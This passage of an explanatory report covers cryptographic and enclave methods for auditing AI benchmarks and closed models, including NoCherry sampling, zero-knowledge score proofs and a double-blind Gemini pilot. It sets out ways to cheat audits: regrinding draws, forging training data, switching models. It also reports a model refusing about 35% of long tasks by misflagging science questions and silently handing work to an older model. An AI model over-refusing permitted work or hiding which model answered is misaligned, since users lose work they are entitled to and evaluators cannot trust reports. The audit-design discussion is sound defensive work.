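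Colorado sets a risk limit for its election audits, then chooses a sample size to meet it. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) set the limit at 5% for statewide contests where officials compare individual ballots with machine records. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit must have no more than a 5% chance of missing it. Officials examine more ballots if the first sample isn't convincing. A NoCherry audit with a fixed 10% share doesn't guarantee any such limit unless the auditor has worked out what share is needed.

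The formulas also assume that reviewers recognise every bad item they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of exposing the owner in the 1,000-item example falls from 65% to about 40%.

### Drawing again until the sample looks good

An owner who dislikes a sample might discard it, make a new commitment with fresh salts and get another draw. This is called grinding. The owner succeeds if at least one draw misses all the bad items, so its chance of escaping after *g* hidden attempts is 1 − *P*ᵍ. In the 1,000-item example, *P* is 0.653, and five attempts raise the chance from 0.35 to

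1 − 0.653⁵ = 0.88

With a new beacon value every three seconds, five attempts would take less than a minute.

Grinding also weakens deterrence. Suppose an owner has one bad item and gains *G* if nobody finds it but loses *R* if somebody does. If the owner makes a single draw that opens 10% of the items, cheating has no expected benefit as long as *R* is at least nine times *G*. If the owner can secretly make five draws, they get caught only if all five include the bad item, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. *R* would then have to be at least 99,999 times *G* to remove the expected benefit.

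NoCherry's website presents repetition as an advantage for someone with a single file, such as a report, who can commit to it repeatedly at a 10% selection rate. After ten commitments, there is a 65% chance that at least one draw has selected the file. This helps an owner who wants an audit, but it also means that an owner who wants to avoid one can repeat the draw until the file is not selected.

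Servers in the earlier draft reported how many commitments a signing key had made in the past hour and the past month, but did not refuse any. An owner could also reset the count by creating a new key.

The published protocol allows one commitment per name. Before the draw, the owner and the auditor agree on a name and number for the audit, such as "mathematics test, audit 1", and on the servers whose receipts the auditor will require. An honest server signs a receipt for only one commitment under that owner's key and that name. Because the auditor requires receipts from every server on the list, one honest server is enough to prevent the owner from getting a complete set for a second commitment.

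The owner could still look at the draw, dislike it and say nothing, which would otherwise look the same as an audit that never started. The auditor therefore queries the servers directly to check whether they hold a commitment under the agreed name. If any server does, and the owner hasn't supplied the receipts and opened the items, the owner fails the audit.

The rule depends on servers keeping their records. In the earlier draft, servers deleted commitments after a month by default, so a server could lose the record that an owner had already used a name.

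Yeoh and colleagues face the same problem in their method for proving that random samples are fresh, because a participant could run the procedure several times in parallel and submit the best result. In their solution, the verifier sets a starting time and accepts the first result published after it, so the participant can't choose among the results.

### Getting the servers to agree

On 7 February 2026, three live NoCherry servers received the same commitment within about two seconds of each other. Two used one drand round to select the items and the third used the next, according to NoCherry's design note *TODO*. Each server had waited for the first beacon value published after the commitment reached it, and a new value came out between those arrivals. An owner who gets two valid samples this way can show whichever looks better.

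The anchor round solves this because every server counts from the round written in the signed commitment. Suppose the anchor's value came out at 12:00:00 and the next two are due at 12:00:03 and 12:00:06. The value at 12:00:06 determines the sample. Servers reject commitments that arrive at or after 12:00:05, which leaves a second for differences between their clocks.

The first version of this rule in the design note used the round immediately after the anchor but accepted anchors up to nine seconds old. An owner could therefore have waited for the deciding value, put the bad items in positions it knew would stay closed, and then registered the list with the old anchor. Counting two rounds ahead and refusing late arrivals prevents this, as long as at least one required server records times honestly.

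Karamuk and colleagues tested the rule with three servers and the live beacon. Without an anchor, the servers chose different rounds in 30 of 60 trials when the first and last arrivals were 1.5 seconds apart, and in all 60 when they were 3 seconds apart. In nearly all of these trials, the different rounds also produced different samples.

They then ran 630 trials with an anchor, making 1,890 submissions. The servers accepted 807, all of which used the correct round, and no two accepting servers disagreed. The acceptance rate was low mainly because, in 420 trials, the researchers deliberately waited one to six seconds before submitting.

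In the other 210 trials, acceptance depended on how the owner's software picked the anchor:

| Source of the anchor | Submissions accepted | Trials accepted by all three servers |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round reported by a public drand relay | 147 of 210 (70%) | 39 of 70 |
| Later of the relay's round and the one given by the computer's clock | 406 of 420 (97%) | 126 of 140 |

Relays often lagged behind the beacon, so the anchor could be nearly out of date before the commitment left the owner's computer. Using the clock as well made this much rarer.

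Partial acceptance could cause problems under the rule of one commitment per name. In 14 of the 140 trials in the second row, at least one server accepted the commitment and at least one refused it. This happened only when the researchers spread the arrivals over 2.5 to 3 seconds. In a real audit, partial acceptance would use up the name but leave the owner without a complete set of receipts. An honest owner with a slow connection would look like one who had abandoned a draw, unless the parties had agreed in advance on what to do.

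All the servers ran locally, so the trials did not measure delays across the internet or drifting clocks. The trials also used an older format of the protocol that lacked some later features. The published format had not yet been used in production.

The protocol needs very little computation. On an Apple laptop, salting and committing to 100,000 items took a fifth of a second, and checking the receipt took 119 milliseconds in batch mode. Checking 10,000 opened items took about a third of a second. Hashing the files takes longer, about 25 seconds for 10 gigabytes. The commitment is about 67 bytes per item, or 6.7 megabytes for 100,000 items, and Karamuk and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree to shrink it.

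### Committing to the wrong set

NoCherry proves that the sample was drawn fairly from the committed list, but it can't show that the list is the real benchmark. An owner could leave bad items off the list and still use them to score models, or even commit to 1,000 excellent questions and test models on a different set.

Elections have better safeguards against this than AI benchmarks, which have no comparable paper record. Colorado counties must confirm that the number of electronic vote records matches the number of ballot cards in the manifest, and that the records add up to the reported results.

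Part of the remedy is to commit to the models' answers as well as the questions. Reviewers could then put the 100 opened questions to the same model and compare its score with the published one. If the model scored 50% on all 1,000 questions, its score on a random 100 should usually fall within about nine percentage points of that. A much larger difference would suggest that the owner had used another set, though this check would miss a few hidden items.

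A test can also be unfair even if the list is complete and every question on it is sound. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models that can each solve half of a large pool of problems. If the owner keeps only problems that model A solves and model B fails, A will score 100% and B will score zero. A random sample of the test would show the same result, because the owner introduced the bias before making the list. Reviewers would need to know how the owner had chosen the questions.

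The draw also reveals nothing about contamination, so the audit would come out clean even if a favoured developer already had all 1,000 questions.

### False identities and dishonest servers

NoCherry limits each signing key to one commitment per name, but anyone can create more keys. An owner could register the same benchmark under five keys and present only the best result. In an optional check, the owner lists its key on a website it controls and the server confirms that the key is there, but one person can own many websites.

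An audit's organisers therefore have to decide who can take part. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use the protocol in a video benchmark that several institutions will run together. Each will join by invitation under a single identity, and the rules will require it to open the selected items. No results are available yet.

Dishonest servers could also help an owner cheat. After the beacon value came out, the owner could keep changing salts until the bad items escaped the draw. In the 1,000-item example, this would take about three tries on average. Every server on the list would then have to sign a false arrival time, because the auditor requires receipts from all of them.

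An outside timestamp would reduce the need for this trust, but it would have to be accurate to within seconds. A time-stamp authority could provide that, but OpenTimestamps is too imprecise. An auditor who can wait could instead use a beacon value from several days later, much as Colorado waits three days before rolling the dice. That would leave enough time for an ordinary timestamp, and small differences between servers would not matter. NoCherry's short wait is mainly useful when people want an answer immediately.

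### The price of opening a secret test

Once the owner publishes a question, it can no longer serve as a secret test for future models. If the owner of a 1,000-question benchmark publishes and retires 10% of the remaining questions at each audit, 478 will be left after seven audits. Replacing the retired questions may be expensive. For FrontierMath, 10% would be about 34 problems, and a specialist would have to write each replacement and others would have to check it. New questions may also have faults, so the owner would have to commit to them and include them in later audits.

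PeerBench tries to reduce the loss by showing reviewers the selected portions as images that they can't copy. This makes casual leaks less likely, but a reviewer can still photograph the screen, and current models can read text in pictures. Another option is to show the items only to a few experts who promise to keep them secret. Outsiders could still check that the beacon had chosen those items, but they would have to trust the experts' judgment of the items' quality.

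The owner can also test a group of frozen models before revealing the sampled questions, then retire those questions before testing the next group. This works better for PeerBench, which plans to replace its questions continually, than for a benchmark whose owner wants to compare models on the same questions for years.

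## Cryptographic certificates and the order of commitments

NoCherry's random draw lets outsiders check the quality of a benchmark. A similar draw can choose test questions after the developer has finished its model. But if the model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders also need evidence that the finished model produced the answers, which a published hash of its weights can't provide. The developer can provide this evidence with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof can show that a secret model reached a certain score.

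### Proving the score of a secret model

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that does this for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. For each question *x*, the developer proves that it knows weights *W* with the published hash *H*(*W*), and that a model with those weights gives the answer *y*. Everyone can see the hash, the question and the answer, but the weights stay secret. The method has four steps:

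1. **Translate.** Software turns the model's calculation into a long list of small equations, called constraints. One might require a certain number to be the product of two others.
2. **Run.** The developer runs the model as usual and records the values that go into the equations.
3. **Prove.** The developer produces a proof that the values satisfy every constraint, including those that compute the hash of the weights.
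4. **Combine.** The developer publishes the proofs for all the questions, and anyone can compare the answers with the answer key. A further proof can cover the marking as well, so that only the total score becomes public.

Checking a proof is much faster than making one because the proof system encodes the values as polynomials. If the developer has broken even one constraint, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so comparing them at one random point almost always exposes the error. The degree here may be in the tens of millions, but there are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from.

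The system also depends on public parameters generated from secret random numbers. Anyone who knew all those secrets could forge proofs. Many people therefore each contribute a share of the secrets, and the parameters are safe as long as at least one of them deletes their share.

In 2024, producing the proofs was extremely slow:

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of the file needed to make proofs |
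|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit recogniser | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 390 MB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

Each token a language model writes requires a separate proof. Proving nanoGPT's one-token answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would take 16 days at 46 minutes a token. Proving 100-token answers would take more than four years, although many computers could share the work.

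Newer systems handle much larger models. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, one system needs 150 seconds a token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core. At that speed, the 500 longer answers would take 87 days. The article also cites a speed of 53 tokens a second, which the company Attestable reported in August 2026 for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 graphics card; the same answers would then take 16 minutes. Attestable labels its result "alpha", and noze warns against using the ratio of the two speeds to measure progress, because the models, hardware and conditions all differ. *Show Me You Comply* (2025), a study of such audits, recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where the computation they require is easiest to justify.

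A developer could still certify one model and serve customers another. South and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. They propose letting customers challenge any answer. The developer would then have to prove that the certified model, identified by its hash, can produce that answer from the customer's input. A proof made later doesn't show that the certified model produced the original answer, but a developer who regularly served a different model would struggle to pass many random challenges.

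### A valid proof of a misleading score

South and colleagues acknowledged that a developer could train a model specifically to do well on the benchmark, prove its score and then serve that same model to customers. The developer would pass every check. In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Luck and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead an auditor.

In a common procedure for certifying models, the auditor sends the test data to the company, which then commits to its model, and sometimes to its training data, and proves that the model passes. Customers can later demand proofs that their answers came from the certified model. The proofs establish how the model performs on that dataset, but the auditor wants to know how it will perform on new cases. Performance on the dataset is evidence of performance on new cases only if the company chose its model without knowing the test data, and the procedure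 doesn't ensure this.

Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. The insurer sees the audit cases in advance and builds a training set that teaches the model to decide those cases correctly and deny almost all other claims. It then trains the model honestly on that data, so a proof of correct training wouldn't help.

They proved that the attack can always be made to work for decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. They also tried it on public employment data, treating the model's negative predictions as denied claims. With the attack at full strength, the model got nearly every audit case right and denied nearly every new one. It was still about 60% accurate on new cases because about 60% of them deserved denial. In another test, a model appeared to treat men and women equally on the audit data but treated them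 almost as differently as possible on new data.

The attack was weaker on neural networks. On the employment data, the networks averaged 88.82% on audit cases and 69.83% on new ones. Luck and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it is much harder to control what a neural network learns. But language models can memorise tests, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed in experiments with copies of the MATH benchmark.

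If an auditor tries to catch the attack by comparing the company's training data with the audit data, the company can evade detection by adding many copies of the audit data to its training set. Two standard statistical tests never detected the forgery. The forged data resembled the audit data more closely than honest data did, because two honest samples differ a little by chance.

Six of the nine published schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. For three of the six, the papers left the timing unclear but suggested using public test data, which a company could study in advance. Of the three schemes that resisted the attack, two keep checking the model after release. The third, a 2022 design by Daniel Kang and others, puts the steps in a safer order. The company commits to its model, the customer commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit. The customer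 reveals the test set only after that. If the company can't prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) found that regulators must not rely on public datasets, because companies could then easily fool them. *AudiFair* proposes a fairness audit that finishes before the model's release and in which a company can't cheat undetected. In contrast, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the company forges its dataset, and relies on trusted sources or additional proofs to establish that the data is genuine.

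### Drawing the test after the model is fixed

Luck and colleagues propose a simple repair: the company commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and the company proves its score on that data. They proved that this works with any sound commitment and proof system. In their version the auditor draws the data, so outsiders have to trust the auditor not to leak it beforehand or to pick easy questions. A public randomness beacon can reduce that trust:

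1. **Commit to the pool.** The evaluator publishes *r*, the Merkle root of a large pool of questions. It also fixes the harness, the scoring rules, the number of questions to draw and the future beacon value that will select them.
2. **Commit to the model.** The developer publishes *c*, a salted hash of the finished weights and settings.
3. **Wait.** Both sides obtain independent timestamps before the beacon releases the chosen value, ρ.
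4. **Draw.** Anyone can compute the seed σ = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *c* ‖ ρ). A published program uses it to shuffle the pool and select the test.
5. **Open.** The evaluator gives the developer the selected questions, with the hashes that link each one to *r*.
6. **Prove.** The developer runs the model and publishes its score, with a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind *c* earned it.

The evaluator should commit first, because an evaluator that had already tried the model could fill the pool with questions the model fails, or with ones it solves. An evaluator with a program that generates questions can commit to the program instead of a pool, then feed it the seed in step 4.

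Including *c* in the seed gives some protection even if the timestamps fail. Suppose a developer waits for the beacon value, sees which questions it selects, and trains a new model on them. The new model has a different hash, which selects different questions.

An evaluator might prefer to get randomness from a verifiable random function, which uses a secret key to turn any input into a random-looking number that others can check. Yeoh and colleagues point out that the outputs are fixed once the public key is published. If the evaluator shared the secret key with the developer, the developer could try many versions of *c* and submit the one with the easiest test. A beacon prevents this unless enough of its operators collude to predict its values.

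### A test of 500 questions from a pool of 10,000

Suppose the pool has 10,000 questions and the draw selects 500. If the model can solve 80% of the pool, it should solve 400 of the 500 on average. The standard deviation of its score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) × √(9,500 / 9,999) = 1.74 percentage points

The second square root is a small correction for drawing from a finite pool without repeats. About 95% of draws will give a score between 76.6% and 83.4%. Halving this margin of error would take about 1,740 questions.

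An auditor who wants a guarantee that holds for any model can use the formula in Luck and colleagues' proof. For a test of *n* questions, the chance that the measured score is off by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2*n*δ²)

With 500 questions, keeping this chance below 5% requires a δ of 6.1 percentage points. Suppose the auditor wants models with a true accuracy of 80% to pass. To avoid failing them by bad luck, it sets the pass mark at 73.9%. But a model with a true accuracy of 67.8% could then pass by luck, so a pass guarantees only that the true accuracy is at least about 68%. With 10,000 freshly drawn questions, δ could be 2 points, which would raise the guarantee to 76% and cut the chance of error below 0.1%. The true error is usually smaller than the formula gives.

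A developer could also grind here by committing to the same model 27 times with different salts, which would produce 27 different tests. As with the 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, its best score would be about two standard deviations too high, which here means 3.5 points. The evaluator must therefore accept only one commitment per developer and publish every result.

Separate draws make it harder to compare models, because one may get easier questions. If two models can each solve 80% of the pool, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The evaluator can reduce this variation by collecting every developer's commitment first and hashing them into one seed, so that all models get the same questions.

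### Training on the whole pool

The draw prevents a developer from tuning its model to the 500 selected questions, because nobody knows which they are until the model is fixed, but the developer could still train on all 10,000.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on its own, and the developer has obtained a share *q* of the pool and made the model memorise the answers. Its expected score is

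*q* + 0.6 × (1 − *q*)

| Questions memorised before the draw | Expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 500 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 80% |
| All 10,000 | 100% |

If the test had been fixed in advance, leaking the right 500 questions would have allowed a perfect score. With the draw, a leak of 500 questions adds only two points, because about 25 of them will appear in the test. A large pool limits the damage from a small leak. But if the developer has the whole pool, every draw gives the same inflated result, and the proof is still valid.

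Every test also uses up part of the pool. If the evaluator retires the 500 questions after each test, the pool will last for 20 tests.

A generator avoids both problems if it can produce far more questions than anyone could memorise. It might take a seed and write arithmetic problems with new numbers. But a developer who has the generator can use it to make millions of practice questions, and the model may learn those particular kinds of problem without getting better at mathematics in general. Keeping the generator secret until the developer has frozen the model would prevent this, though the evaluator would then have a secret to keep, just as with a pool.

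### One public test for many auditors

Generated tests also take less work to audit. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a public test that any number of auditors can use to check claims about the same model. The parties first fix the model, the generator, the scoring rules and the method for turning a public value into seeds. A later lottery result or beacon value determines the questions. The developer runs the model on all of them once, and each auditor rechecks only a few answers.

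Suppose the developer says its model solved 85% of 500 questions when it solved 80%. At least 25 of the reported results must be false, and an auditor who rechecks 60 questions at random has only about a 4% chance of missing all 25. In general, the number of checks an auditor needs to catch an exaggeration of size *g* is proportional to 1/*g*, while the number a developer needs to measure the score from scratch to within about *g* is proportional to 1/*g*². Couteau and colleagues proved that no method can improve on these rates.

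The same model outputs can be used to estimate several measures, such as accuracy and the rate of harmful answers. The number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of measures. By the error formula above, estimating one measure to within 2 points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 questions, and estimating ten takes about 7,500.

Each auditor has to choose privately which answers to check, after the developer has committed to all its results. If the public value also determined that choice, the developer could report those answers honestly and lie about the rest.

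Couteau and colleagues assume the developer can't change the model after seeing the test, which is the weakness Luck and colleagues identified. Zero-knowledge proofs and a commitment to the model could enforce this assumption. The developer would need to prove only the 60 answers an auditor selected, instead of all 500. At nanoGPT's proving speed, this would take about two days instead of 16.

Auditors and developers may also disagree about whether an answer is correct, especially when people do the marking. If they disagree on a share κ of the answers, the method works only when *g* is more than 2κ. With 3% disagreement, for instance, an auditor can't reliably detect an exaggeration of less than 6 points. Detecting a 10-point exaggeration would take roughly six times as many checks as it would with no disagreement.

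These savings in questions require a generator. If the test has to use real cases, such as conversations with customers, the auditor needs to collect fresh cases in proportion to 1/*g*², and Couteau and colleagues proved that help from the developer can't reduce this requirement. Auditors could share one collection, but they would all have to trust whoever gathered it.

Generated questions may also differ from the ones people ask. A standard measure of the difference is the total variation distance. For any set of questions, a generated question and a real one each have some probability of being in the set, and the distance is the largest gap between those two probabilities across all sets. If the distance is 0.1, a model's true score on real questions could be up to 10 points higher or lower than its score on generated ones. Couteau and colleagues' protocols don't measure this distance,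 so auditors have to estimate it separately.

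## The Gemini double-blind pilot: testing a closed model on a secret test set

Questions written by people avoid the mismatch between generated and real questions, but the evaluator has to keep them secret. A commitment can't keep them secret once the test begins, because the evaluator normally has to send the questions to the closed model's owner. The owner may delete them, store them for a month or, if its terms allow, train its next model on them.

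Researchers have exposed many test questions this way. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of papers that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In 42% of the papers, the researchers may have accessed the models under terms that let OpenAI use the text to improve its products. These researchers sent about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks in total. The survey measured only exposure, so OpenAI may have trained on few or none of these items.

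Evaluators mostly protect themselves with contracts. The strictest contract in common use is a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the company promises not to store the text. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside testing protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation announces record scores only on tasks it has not published. It calls one set of these tasks fully private and "theoretically free from leakage", and another semi-private, because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to outside companies. The foundation's testing policy reads: "We require zero data retention agreements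 with all model providers we test" (ARC Prize).

In June 2026 this rule conflicted with the data-retention requirement in Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Both positions were reasonable, because a company that keeps prompts can investigate misuse of a powerful model but can't promise an evaluator that no copy of the test exists.

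The standoff did not extend to Anthropic's next major release, Opus 5. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported verified scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize demands zero data retention from every provider it tests, so Anthropic presumably agreed to it for Opus 5, though the tasks' protection would still have depended on Anthropic keeping its promise.

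A second problem with Fable 5 was that evaluators could not always tell from an answer which model had written it. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The service recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the response. The evaluators therefore compared models separately on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and on tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed.

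### Two ways to compute on secrets

An evaluator could avoid both problems by running the model on a machine that neither side can see inside and that can prove which software it runs. In 2024, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research India built a platform for private benchmarks that offers five arrangements. Three rely on trusting someone: the model's owner with the questions, the benchmark's owner with the model, or a third party with both. The fourth uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor. The fifth uses secure multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result from secret inputs without showing them to each other or relying on special hardware.

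A single multiplication shows how multi-party computation works and why it is slow. Suppose a number in the evaluator's question is *x* = 7 and a weight in the developer's model is *w* = 5. To keep the example small, both sides use only the last two digits of every result. A preliminary step supplies two random numbers, *a* = 62 and *b* = 38, and the last two digits of their product, *c* = 56. It splits each into two random-looking shares and gives one share to each side, so neither side knows *a*, *b* or *c*. The two sides then work out and reveal

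*d* = *x* − *a* = 45  and  *e* = *w* − *b* = 67

These values reveal nothing about 7 or 5, because *a* and *b* are random and secret. The product is

*xw* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de* = 56 + 1,710 + 4,154 + 3,015 = 8,935

whose last two digits are 35. Each side can compute a share of this sum from the shares it holds, and they learn the answer only by combining them. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each token, so the exchanges add up.

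Rajore and colleagues timed the options using Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and a public test of 5,153 items. They estimated the time per item from ten samples, and multiplying by 5,153 gives the time for the whole test.

| Arrangement | Time per item | Time for the whole test | Data transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine run by a trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 4 minutes 33 seconds | 26 GB |
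| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 4 minutes 36 seconds | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1% to the running time. It added 18% for BERT, a much smaller model that takes less than two milliseconds per item, so the percentage depends on the workload. Multi-party computation took about 230 times as long as the enclave, even with a fast connection between the two machines. It also required both sides to know the model's architecture, and the efficient version assumed that both would follow the protocol. Multi-party computation has become more efficient over the years, but these drawbacks explain why later trials with commercial models used enclaves.

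### How an evaluator checks an enclave

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the guarantees an enclave offers and how to build a test on them. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

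Encryption doesn't help if the program inside the enclave sends the questions to someone. The evaluator therefore has to know exactly what software is running, which takes three steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A common method keeps a running value, *m*, and updates it for each layer with *m*ₙₑw = Hash(*m*ₒₗd ‖ Hash(layer)). Changing any layer changes the final value.
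2. **Reproducible builds.** A measurement is only a number until someone knows which software produces it. The developers therefore publish the source code and a build process that always gives exactly the same file. Anyone can rebuild the software and calculate the expected measurement, and one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.
3. **Attestation.** The evaluator sends the enclave a new random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The evaluator checks the signature and the measurements before sending any data.

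The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The evaluator uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so that the questions go to the software described in the report and not to another machine with a copy of the report.

The measurements describe the software as it loaded. Trask and colleagues warn that if the enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could change the code after the chip had signed its report. The operating system must therefore have such features turned off. Their suggestion that an enclave would automatically halt if a model altered its own harness also seems too optimistic, because a change made in memory after loading need not alter a hash taken earlier.

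Model developers may also want to keep their code secret, which makes it hard for an evaluator to confirm that the code won't leak the test. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none that can open a network connection. The other side can't read the hidden code but knows what kinds of operations it contains.

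A test then runs as follows, using PySyft, an open-source program that manages the exchange:

1. One side rents the enclave and starts it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Both sides request and check an attestation report.
3. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test so that each can write compatible code.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and any scoring code.
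5. Each side reviews the other's code, including the certificate for any hidden parts. The enclave runs only what both have approved.
6. The enclave sends the results to whichever side or sides they agreed on beforehand.

### What the partners ran

Google DeepMind announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. Isaac and colleagues presented it as a way to avoid the usual choice between showing the company the questions and giving the evaluator the model. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft.

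The pilot consisted of two tests. In the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In the second, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content considered harmful in Singapore.

AILuminate grades the safety of AI products by their responses to hazardous requests. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. The pilot drew on a reserve that no model had ever processed, which mattered because an enclave can't undo an earlier leak. The reserve covered topics such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

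The model ran in a virtual machine in Google's cloud, on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card and an Intel processor that encrypted the machine's memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its own staff judged. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google did not see the prompts or responses in either test, and the evaluators did not see the model's weights.

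The partners published very little about the results. Isaac and colleagues direct readers to the technical report for findings, but Trask and colleagues give no safety scores, number of prompts or running time. They put the computing overhead at under 5%, but took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. It is plausible, since Rajore and colleagues measured 1% on Llama 2. The pilot showed that the partners could complete such a test, but outsiders learned nothing about how safe Gemini was.

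The announcement called the pilot the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The claim to be first depends on those qualifiers, because Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried an earlier version of the system in 2024. That trial used GPT-2 and five questions from a biology dataset, all of them public, whereas the new pilot protected a model and a test set that were both secret. "Frontier-class" is a generous term for a lightweight model from the generation before Gemini 3. Larger models need many graphics cards working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work.

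"Double-blind" also means something different here than in medicine, where neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The pilot hid only the prompts, responses and weights. AVERI's staff knew that they were judging Gemini, so a judge's opinion of Google could still have biased their judgments. Google knew which organisations were testing its model and, in broad terms, what for.

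Trask and colleagues say that computation is no longer the main obstacle to such tests. Legal agreements and code review take more effort, so the method is easier to justify for a yearly safety audit than for every new model version.

### Google on both sides of the lock

The usual argument for an enclave assumes that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't conspire against the customer. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and was the company the evaluators wanted to hide the prompts from.

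The technical report describes three gaps in the protection. The first concerns the code that ran Gemini. Google's engineers judged that rewriting it with only open-source components would be too difficult, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The code communicated with the rest of the system through sockets that connect programs on the same machine, but this doesn't rule out that the hidden parts could have opened another connection.

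The second gap concerns the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody else can rebuild the same file and confirm the measurement independently.

The third is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. In principle, Google could have vouched for an ordinary machine that recorded everything. There is no sign that it did, and doing so would have required fraud by people at the company. But the pilot protects much better against accidental leaks, such as a log file ending up in a training set, than against deliberate cheating.

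| Trusted party | What others relied on it for | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intel and NVIDIA | Secret chip keys and sound firmware, some of it closed | Someone forges a report or reads the enclave's memory |
| Google Cloud | Honest attestation reports | The prompts go to a machine that isn't protected |
| Google DeepMind | Model code that AVERI could not fully inspect | Hidden code copies the prompts |
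| MLCommons and the prompt writers | Secrecy before the test | A developer gets the prompts in advance |
| AVERI | Fair judging and full reporting | The published verdict doesn't match the responses |

The closed firmware is less worrying than it may appear, because every customer with the same chip gets the same version, and a cloud company can't substitute a special version for a particular evaluator. Running the test on another company's cloud and checking the chipmakers' signatures directly would remove Google from the second row. The evaluator would still need a way to inspect or confine the model's code.

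### Tying the score to the committed test

An enclave can also provide evidence that the committed test and model were the ones that ran, which a commitment alone cannot. Suppose the evaluator has published a Merkle root for its questions and the developer has published a salted hash of its weights. The program in the enclave could recompute both from the files it receives and run the test only if both matched. It could then sign a statement containing the root, the hash of the weights, the measurement of the harness and the score. Anyone could check that statement against the earlier commitments without seeing the questions or weights.

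A zero-knowledge proof gives the same assurance without requiring trust in a chip, but it takes far more computation. If the approved software can run only the committed weights, the enclave's signature also rules out model switching, in which an older model writes some of the answers. This kind of switching complicated the Fable 5 tests.

Trask and colleagues do not describe publishing such commitments for the pilot. The participants could check the enclave, but readers have to trust them about which model and prompts it contained. The technical report mentions AILuminate versions 1.0 and 1.4 in different places. Both may be correct, since one refers to the prompts and the other to the hazard definitions, but a published root would have settled which prompts AVERI used.

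Even a signed score would apply only to the model inside the enclave. To know they are getting that model, customers would still need a version promise like the one Cruz and Aji proposed, or a service that runs in an enclave with the same published hash. An enclave also can't hide questions from a company that already has them under a contract, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath.

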